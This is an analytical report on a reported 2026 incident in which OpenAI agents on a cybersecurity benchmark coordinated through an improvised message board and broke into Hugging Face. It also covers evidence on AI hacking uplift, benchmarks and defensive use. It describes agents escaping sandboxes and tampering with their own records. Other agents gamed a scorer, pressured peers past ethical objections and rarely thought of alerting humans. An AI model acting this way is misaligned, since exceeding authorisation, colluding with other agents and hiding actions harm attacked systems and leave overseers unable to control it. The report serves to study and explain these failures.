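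Swarm traces wrongly states that nobody had disclosed any of these details before. OpenAI had reported in August that its agents reached Hugging Face's messaging system and chained public web services together. The Slack searches do appear to be new, as does the finding that stolen credentials were still on public web pages more than two months after the attack. Hugging Face had revoked the credentials in July, so they no longer worked, but it did not know about these particular links until the researchers reported them on 21 September.

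### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and almost entirely text. It contains no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference three weeks earlier, as Forlini (2026) points out in the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's timeline is slightly shorter but includes code and evidence from its systems.

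Forlini also notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. This is the most important omission. ExploitGym comes with standard instructions that a company can change, and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about them. The agents disobeyed if they were told to stay inside the sandbox, but if they were only asked for a solution, they did something their developers had failed to rule out. OpenAI's experiments suggest that instructions and harness together can change this behaviour a hundredfold, so outsiders need the original wording to understand the attack.

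Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which covers events from 26 June to 13 July. It doesn't cover the warning in late May or the alert on 19 July. The public depends almost entirely on OpenAI for information about what its staff knew on those dates.

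## Did the agents' help to one another make the difference?

The agents' help to one another probably made the difference. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials and methods that other agents had posted on the message board, and a shared project on the board gave many of them a reason to attack. But no one has tested this by running the same agents with the message board blocked, and a single agent might have got in too, given enough time.

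### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

Most of the evidence on cooperation comes from Wijk and colleagues. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. The reading used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI supplied free, and the investigators took no other payment.

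The original plan was for a single two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. After the investigators reported the gap, OpenAI invited them back and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and found the likely author of 99. This check makes the counts of agents and messages some of the most reliable figures in the case.

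Wijk and colleagues' conclusions about how the agents behaved are less certain. They noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. This may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. The model also made errors that they missed for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A small share of the agents had tampered with the records of their own actions, though they found only small tests of tampering.

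The limits on access matter more than the number of transcripts for determining what caused the cooperation. The investigators could not run the internal research model, which OpenAI had closed even to its own researchers, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could also remove confidential material before publication, and it removed some details of the model's training. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they worried, while negotiating the text, about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings.

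### What the agents did for one another

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues do not give the number of agents that OpenAI had started with each model, so we can't tell from these percentages whether Sol was less inclined to join.

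About half of the messages and files passed on information or ideas, and another quarter were questions or requests. The first message on the main board came from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Within an hour, another agent had posted a theory of how to work out the answer to any task, and a third agent later confirmed it. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages.

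The board also preserved knowledge that would otherwise have been lost when an agent's budget ran out. About ten hours after starting the board, the founding agent handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent became an important coordinator, sending about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to it. During the attack on Hugging Face, other agents took over most of the coordination and assigned separate parts of the job.

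Over four days, the agents developed ways to keep order. They claimed tasks, asked others to hold off and vetoed proposals. At least two agents came up with the idea of a personal mailbox, apparently independently, but the first mailbox never received a message. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

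Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it could not see how the scorer treated it. Agents near the end of their budgets therefore volunteered for experiments that would post results to the board after the agents had stopped. Others tried to make their test environments restart. In one early attempt, the volunteer never came back, and the other agents warned one another not to repeat it.

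Wijk and colleagues call this altruism. The word describes the effect well enough, but the agents often sacrificed little. Many volunteers had little budget left or had written that the scorer would fail them anyway. One agent was told that it had nothing to lose and that its information "saves hundreds". The agent that had first proposed the reporting experiments decided that the risk to its own task was too great when its turn came. Others gave up more, including an agent that agreed, after pressure from others, to end its run early with a very large budget unspent.

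Few agents seem to have joined the attack mainly to be helpful. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. The categories overlap, and nobody checked the classifications closely. If they are roughly right, agents joined mostly because they saw an opportunity on the board that looked useful for their own tasks.

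### Duplicated work and a shared mistake

The agents also hindered one another. The main coordinator wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". Another agent said it would take a risky step unless someone vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a complaint that one agent's programs on Hugging Face's servers were blocking everyone else's and that it had ignored requests to pause. Agents also posted confident forecasts, based on very few cases, of when their environments would restart. Others changed their plans to fit these forecasts, but the restarts did not happen.

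The agents' worst mistake was to believe that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer as well as whether it was correct. They had concluded this from the research paper on ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version made no such check. They already knew how to produce correct answers and could have submitted them on 9 July for full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort and did nothing for their scores. The false belief spread through the board as efficiently as real discoveries did, and no agent could report back from a successful submission to correct it.

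OpenAI quotes two agents that read the board, called the activity unethical or "clearly infrastructure hacking", and declined to join. Some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it.

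More often, agents dropped their objections. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Another reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that its task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which tried to do so.

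These cases suggest that the board affected what agents were willing to do as well as what they could do. An agent working alone would have had the same doubts, but no approval from another agent to settle them. It might still have found its own reasons to continue, as agents under pressure to finish a task sometimes do.

### Why separate agents worked together

In some training tasks, OpenAI's models could give parts of a job to subagents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes the models carried this habit over to tasks without the tool. In rare cases during training, an agent left a note in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself, and other agents found it and began to reply. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the internal research model, the overall rate of unapproved communication stayed about the same,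 but more serious forms, such as sharing data, became much more common.

The model may also have learned where to look. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training it on 11 June, about a month after earlier models started leaving notes in the package service, so it could have learned from those notes directly as well as picking up a general habit of teamwork.

Other companies have reasons to train for teamwork too. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was "not so surprised" by the agents' behaviour, because collaboration between agents is an industry trend. Hugging Face hosts spaces where people can add their agents to a group that coordinates through a shared message board.

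The agents that went looking for help probably did so because their tasks were impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and tasks from this group made up 93% of those discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to take part. These two causes are hard to separate, because an agent with a solvable task can finish and stop, which leaves it less time to find the board than an agent with an impossible task has.

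Having impossible tasks also gave the agents a common aim. A general way to satisfy the scorer would have helped all of them, whereas an exploit for one program would often have been useless to agents working on other programs. It probably also helped that most of the agents were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed to contain too little context, and suggest that this was because the models and their tasks were similar.

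These explanations are plausible and compatible, but nobody has measured how much each contributed. The internal research model's training cannot explain everything, because GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full study would need outside researchers to run the models in similar situations and, ideally, remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed, neither of which Wijk and colleagues could do.

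### How sharing changes the odds

A simple example shows how much sharing could matter. Suppose a task has three stages that must be completed in order, and each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of completing each stage. An agent working alone has to succeed three times in a row, so its chance of finishing is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The chance that at least one of the 100 finishes is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5%.

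Now suppose that whenever an agent completes a stage, it posts the result and all the others can start from there. The group fails a stage only if all 100 agents fail it, which has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Its chance of completing all three stages is

(1 − 0.9^100)³ ≈ 99.99%.

The group does better because it can combine one agent's success at the first stage with other agents' successes at the second and third, even though no agent has become more skilled.

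Sharing also allows more attempts. Without it, about 10 of the 100 agents reach the second stage and one reaches the third, so together they make about 111 attempts. With it, all 100 can try every stage, which makes 300. If the group were limited to 111 attempts, or 37 at each stage, its chance of completing all three stages would still be (1 − 0.9^37)³, or about 94%. In this example, most of the gain comes from combining results rather than from the extra attempts.

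Real agents would gain less from sharing, because copies of one model tend to overlook the same things. Suppose there is a 20% chance at each stage that none of the agents can find the solution, and that otherwise each has a 12.5% chance of finding it. Each agent's average chance is still 10%, but the group now finishes only about 51% of the time with sharing and 9% without it. Adding another thousand agents would hardly improve the 51%, since they would get stuck at the same stages.

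False reports reduce the gain further. If an agent wrongly announces that it has completed a stage, the whole group may build on a result that doesn't work. Agents on the message board often reproduced a finding before relying on it, which helps but takes effort. They kept their belief about the scorer because they had no good way to test it.

In the example, each lone agent also gets only one attempt at each stage. If it could make ten independent attempts at each stage, its chance of completing a stage would rise to about 65%, and its chance of finishing the whole task to about 28%. With 100 such agents, at least one would almost certainly finish without any sharing, so cooperation would mainly save time. This matters for the Hugging Face case because some of OpenAI's agents had budgets large enough to run for days.

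### Could one agent have done it alone?

OpenAI writes that pooling their work took the agents "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Wijk and colleagues make a similar but narrower claim. They list several milestones in the agents' efforts to understand and deceive the scorer, and say that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached them by itself.

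For some of those efforts, the claim hardly needs a comparison to support it, because an agent that stops when it submits its answer cannot learn what happens next. Another agent has to receive that information. This argument doesn't apply to breaking into a company, where an agent can usually see whether each step has worked and try again. Wijk and colleagues are also more cautious in a footnote, saying it is difficult to determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

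Single agents accomplished a good deal. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and, the next morning, the first way to extract private information from the company's servers. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the machines that ran their sandboxes. In May, an agent searching for a missing file tried an exposed Hugging Face credential. One persistent agent could perhaps have combined such steps.

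In July, however, several agents contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. The agent that found Hugging Face credentials was following up a request from the board's founder. When that agent discovered the first flaw, another reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds turned to the same target. About eleven hours later, a different agent was the first to run its own command on one of the servers. The agents also used an outside application that others had already taken over.

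Cooperation therefore seems to have made the attack much faster and broader. Spreading from one server program to several clusters in under 13 hours is easier when many agents can work on different parts at once. The attack might not have happened at all without cooperation, since the request for credentials came from the board. There is much less support for the claim that no single agent could have broken in.

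The sharp drop in activity against Hugging Face at the end of the attack can't show how much the attack had depended on its coordinators. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, probably because of something outside their control. All eleven of the agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had ranked as the most important coordinators were gone by early that day, but many ordinary agents had stopped too, and the agents that remained had found little about the scorer that gave them reason to continue.

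A better comparison group would be the tens of thousands of agents that never found the message board. If agents with the same tasks and budgets had made little progress against outside systems, that would be good evidence that cooperation mattered. Wijk and colleagues could not make this comparison because OpenAI had selected most of their transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board. An even cleaner test would be an experiment in which researchers gave identical agents the same tasks in an isolated copy of the network and let only half of them exchange messages. OpenAI has shut down the internal research model, so for now this experiment would need another model. Controlled tests of other agent teams are only a partial substitute.

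### Other cases of unapproved cooperation

A METR report from May 2026, before the attack, recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Some agents escaped their sandboxes or gave themselves extra privileges, and others fabricated results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied information for the report. The count covers misconduct in general, so it doesn't show how often agents helped one another. It also can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out.

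Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions online during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. This is further evidence of poor control, but it is again of little use for judging cooperation.

A much closer parallel came to light on 4 September. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a small, volunteer-run German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents' task was to look things up on the web, which they were allowed to read but not write to. They still used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, considers the case less severe than the attack on Hugging Face but still worrying.

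Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 names over six weeks. The agents chose the names themselves, so this may not be the number of agents. Ars Technica also says the work was probably a test of hacking ability, but the researchers describe it as looking up information on the web. The researchers' description is more likely to be right because they had studied the posts. If so, agents can start to cooperate without permission even when their assigned work has nothing to do with hacking.

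The researchers think these were probably different agents from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Two groups with the same idea are better evidence of a general tendency than one group, however large. But the two groups are not fully independent, because both apparently came from OpenAI and may have had similar training. Even within the July test, agents had begun using another board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder didn't know about the earlier one.

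Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the July attack had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of such boards among other companies' agents, but give no details. There may be more cases that nobody has disclosed. The researchers who found the wiki posts believe that OpenAI had noticed the posts earlier and had not disclosed them.

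The wiki is weaker evidence that cooperation makes agents better at breaking into systems. Copying an answer another agent has posted saves work, but it requires much less coordination than spreading through a company's network. In both cases, agents with similar tasks found a place where they could all write, which their developers had never meant as a channel between them.

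## How much does AI add to what an attacker can do?

How much AI adds depends on who is attacking and which models they have. In the most informative trial published so far, people with chatbots from 2025 did not do clearly better at hacking exercises than people without them. By April 2026, coding agents could complete the same exercises almost unaided. There is still no published trial of people working with agents like these, and most tests leave out the staff who would try to stop a real attack.

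### Why a break-in doesn't measure uplift

Uplift is an attacker's chance of success with AI minus the same attacker's chance at the same task without it. It can also be the time or money AI saves the attacker.

Suppose Ana and Ben each use an AI agent to attack ten small companies, and each gets into six. Ana is a beginner who would have got into none of them without AI, so her uplift is 60 percentage points. Ben is a professional who would have got into five, so his is 10 points. Incident reports about the two would look much the same, because they describe only what happened with AI. The reports may not give the success rate with AI either, since investigators can easily find the six victims but miss the four failed attempts.

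Speed matters too. If the agent lets Ben attack 50 companies in the time he used to need for 10, he breaks into 30 instead of 5. At his old success rate, he would have broken into 25 of the 50, so speed accounts for 20 of the 25 extra break-ins.

The criminal cases are hard to interpret for this reason. The novice who got into at least 14 companies with Claude probably resembles Ana, but nobody knows what he would have managed without it. Hacktron's experience includes a comparison, but only between versions of Claude, so it shows what a newer model added over an older one.

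### Trials with and without AI

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted security challenges that included three complete attack chains. Half could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

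Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful gain. If half of the participants were novices, about 40 novices had AI and 40 did not. With groups of that size and completion rates near one half, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 22 percentage points, so an 18-point gain could be real and still not be statistically significant.

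Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either, and they exclude people who did not finish. If AI helped some weaker participants finish slowly when they would otherwise not have finished at all, the true speedup for a given person could be larger. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, so it may have been better at helping people start than at helping them finish.

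Refusals also held people back. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those refused had to follow up three or more times. An attacker with an unrestricted model might have gained more.

The models in the trial were soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The human participants had had eight hours and a chatbot. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no real security knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a process hung.

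For the harder chains, this suggests an uplift close to 100 percentage points for a novice who can install Claude Code. This is an inference, because RAND did not recruit a new group of people to use the agent, but the gap is so large that a new trial would be unlikely to reverse the conclusion for these exercises. The result is much weaker evidence about real companies, whose networks were not set up to make the attack possible.

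Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on a target, although the two models never exchanged a message. An attacker could benefit in the same way from a system that its owner had only partly repaired after an earlier break-in.

Contests have more participants than trials but give weaker comparisons. In NeuroGrid, a competition run by the training company Hack The Box, 87 of 120 AI-assisted teams (about 73%) completed at least one challenge, compared with 441 of 958 teams without AI (46%). The teams chose whether to use AI, and those able to set up an agent may already have been more skilled. Hack The Box also uses the results to recommend more training, which it sells. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the AI-assisted teams' advantage shrank as human expertise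 increased, and the best teams with and without AI performed almost equally in some subjects. This fits the RAND trial's tentative finding that novices gain more from AI.

Other evidence from human studies is limited. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) is a case study of one undergraduate without hacking experience who used an AI framework on competition tasks. It can show how a beginner works with such a tool but not how much the tool adds.

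Research on defenders has found larger effects. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) reports that administrators who manage the rules for signing in to company systems were 48% more accurate on average, and 43% faster at equal accuracy, when they used a purpose-built AI agent. There seems to be no equivalent trial for attackers. One would be useful because the chatbots that RAND tested were neither agents nor built for the task.

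### One agent or a team on the same budget

A team of agents usually uses more computing power than one agent, so a fair comparison has to give both the same total computing budget. *PACE* (2026) reviews several such comparisons, and most of them don't favor teams. Tran and Kiela found that a single agent allowed the same amount of reasoning matched or beat a group that debated its answers. Ferreira and colleagues found in 5,500 runs with 23 models that debate often did no better than having a model answer several times and taking the most common answer.

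Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations of agents that use tools. Teams of agents helped less as the underlying model became more competent, and they made results worse once the model's success rate passed about 45%. If that holds for hacking, better models will reduce the benefit of adding agents.

But these studies cover general reasoning tasks. The closest evidence on hacking comes from *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), which compares AI systems for penetration testing, meaning authorised attempts to break into a system. Three of the top six systems used a single agent, and on easy challenges most single-agent systems did about as well as the best multi-agent ones. Because these are finished products that differ in much more than the number of agents, the ranking can't show how much using several agents helps.

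None of this contradicts the evidence that sharing helped OpenAI's agents in July, because each agent had its own budget, so together they had far more computing power than any one of them. In the earlier three-stage example, by contrast, the team was limited to 111 attempts in total, divided equally among the stages, and it finished about 94% of the time. A single agent that made all 111 attempts and moved to the next stage after each success would finish about 99.9% of the time, because it would not waste attempts on a stage it had already completed.

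However, the team would finish much sooner, leaving defenders less time to react, and an attacker may care more about that than about cost. A team can also suit long jobs if a single agent loses track of what it has tried. No equal-budget experiment has tested either advantage in a simulated break-in.

### What ExploitGym scores measure

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, covers one stage of an attack, turning a vulnerability into a working exploit. The agent starts with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The test contains 898 real vulnerabilities, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system.

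With two hours and one attempt per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120, and the next best model solved 54. Wang and colleagues had switched off some standard protections in the target software. Restoring these protections for the tasks that the models had solved stopped most of the exploits, but Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21.

The models also ran without their makers' safety filters. With OpenAI's default filters on and ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any of the exploits. ExploitGym scores are therefore better evidence of what an attacker could do with an unrestricted model than of what an ordinary customer could do.

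Companies have since reported higher scores. The June figures come from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, the September figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the latest from Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026).

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% |
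| May | Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% |
| June | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1, tested in a version with fewer safeguards | 30.4% |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% |

The rise is partly due to changes in the test. GPT-5.5 appears twice, and its second score is almost double its first. OpenAI ran the September tests of its own models without a time limit, though it says this made little difference. A difference in scoring may matter more. Wang and colleagues counted a success only if the agent used the flaw it had been given. GPT-5.5 obtained the flag on 210 tasks, or 23.4%, but used another route on 90 of them. In the July test, OpenAI did not check the route. If its published scores also leave out this check, that could explain most of the gap between GPT-5.5's two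 scores.

A perfect score is probably impossible under the original rule. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the ExploitGym team's estimate that 60–70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code. A score of 48.5% would then be about three-quarters of the attainable maximum.

Models may also know about old vulnerabilities from their training. To check this, OpenAI tested its models on 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39%, compared with 100% on ExploitBench, an older test of the same engine. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or 11.5% when allowed longer runs. Some of the recent flaws may not be exploitable, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole drop. Still, an attacker using a newly found flaw would probably get results closer to the lower figures.

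### What a second company's model adds

The original ExploitGym results also allow a rough estimate of the benefit of mixing models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both solved 91 tasks, so together they solved

157 + 120 − 91 = 186,

which is 29 more than Mythos Preview alone. This is a real gain in coverage, but it requires a second attempt at every task, and another attempt by the same model might have helped as well.

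Wang and colleagues also let Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 work for up to six hours per task. These longer runs raised the number of tasks solved by at least one model from 190 to 239. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, so Mythos Preview must have solved most of the 49 additional tasks. More time with the strongest model therefore seems to have added more than a second company's model did. The longer runs used more computing power, so this isn't an equal-budget comparison either.

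### Epoch's index and the UK's simulated networks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber tests into an index to avoid relying on any one test. Most of the tests measure exploit writing. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The index compares models with earlier models, so it measures the pace of progress rather than how much a model helps a person.

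Epoch found less evidence of a jump in models' ability to find vulnerabilities. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline, soon after Anthropic had given selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners, so this is a rare case in which the newer model's contribution can be separated from that of earlier tools.

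The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, known as a cyber range. One of its ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

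The AI Security Institute then built harder networks, the hardest of which was Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 in computing. A set-up error had given the model a head start, and its safeguards were off.

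Models' cyber abilities have improved faster than the people measuring them expected. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

### Missing defenders and unfamiliar networks

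A simulated network usually gives the model a foothold at the start. The Last Ones also has an intentional path to the goal and doesn't penalize actions that would set off alarms. Alarms could make a long attack much less likely to succeed. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting staff who then stopped the intruder. Only about 19% of runs that would otherwise have succeeded would reach the end, because 0.95^32 ≈ 0.19. A model that learned to avoid detection would do better, but tests without defenders can't measure that skill.

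Tests on real software partly address this problem. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, in which models attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws or prepared route. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The improvement is large, but success is much less certain on FrontierCyber than on Zero Energy.

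Real attackers can also search thousands of organisations for one that has neglected its updates, while most tests give the model a fixed target. The groups that CrowdStrike studied used older models to get into many organisations through common weaknesses. A model that fails against a well-run company may still be good enough for a criminal who can choose an easier target.

Cheating can also distort scores. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An answer that a model gets by cheating is poor evidence of whether it could carry out the intended attack.

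It is also hard to keep the tests difficult enough. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Once several models score near the maximum, a test no longer distinguishes them. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders, which will make the tests more expensive and their results dependent on the defenders' skill.

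### How far behind are open-weight models?

Makers of open-weight models can't withdraw them after release or monitor private copies. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore the time defenders have before attackers can use similar capabilities without safeguards or monitoring.

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months as of July 2026. The lag was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The institute considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

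Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its American counterpart, found the model well behind the leading closed models. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

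Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so only about three months earlier. That lag looks short if an attacker needs just one success. It looks longer if the attacker needs a reliable tool, because Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the target program on ExploitBench, while the best models did so on 20 of 41 tasks on average.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was less capable, but an attacker could try it on many more targets for the same money.

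If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, open-weight models could match GPT-6 Astra's September capabilities between January and April 2027. The institute does not predict this. Its estimate does not show that open-weight developers can keep up with jumps in capability as large as those since April, and Kimi K3's results suggest they had not kept up by July.

### Which way do the incident reports mislead?

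Only real incidents can show what attackers do with these capabilities, but the published cases are a biased selection. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, public knowledge comes from a few sources, including occasional reports from security firms and AI companies' own announcements.

Several of the most detailed accounts come from servers and logs that attackers left exposed, so careless attackers are overrepresented. This makes attackers look less skilled than they are and probably hides some of the most serious operations. It may also exaggerate how much AI helps attackers on average, if careless attackers are more often novices and novices gain more from AI.

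An AI company's count of AI-assisted attacks will be too low, because it sees only the use of its own models. But Anthropic, for example, may overestimate Claude's share of a single attack if Claude did most of the work that Anthropic could see. AI companies also tend to publish cases they have disrupted, which makes their detection look better than it would if the missed cases were included.

Security firms sell protection, so they gain when attacks seem frequent, new and hard to stop. This encourages them to emphasize AI's role in attacks. AI companies have mixed incentives, because a model that seems dangerous also seems capable, but its misuse embarrasses the company that made it. Both kinds of company can choose which cases to publish, so the public picture could be wrong even if every published case is true.

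Many victims also never learn that an intruder used AI, because an exploit looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. AI companies can't see some attacks either, so the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than the published cases suggest. But AI may have helped less, on average, in the unpublished attacks, because an attack in which it made little difference is less likely to be publicized.

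## Does defending with AI lower the risk or add to it?

AI lowers the risk when it finds flaws or sorts evidence, but adds to it when an agent that reads hostile material can also run commands. In July 2026 Hugging Face used an open-weight model to work out within hours what its intruders had done. The same month, researchers got agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to run an attacker's program during a security check. No published study seems to compare similar companies with and without defensive agents, so the overall effect has to be judged without that evidence.

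### OpenAI's case for more AI in defence

In its August report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI calls for "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes". A group of agents can follow many more leads at once than a human intruder. The agents can also share what they find and combine weaknesses that look harmless on their own. If a careless change opens a gap, an attacker may soon find it. OpenAI therefore recommends that companies have their own agents attack their systems continuously, to test whether protections still work after each change.

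Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, makes the same case to other companies in *The Defender's Window*. He says AI now sorts almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person sees them. He also had GPT-5.6 Sol examine his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and spent an hour fixing them, including settings he would not have known how to correct. He thinks many were probably not exploitable on their own. OpenAI sells the tools he recommends, and a simple website is much easier to secure than a company's network.

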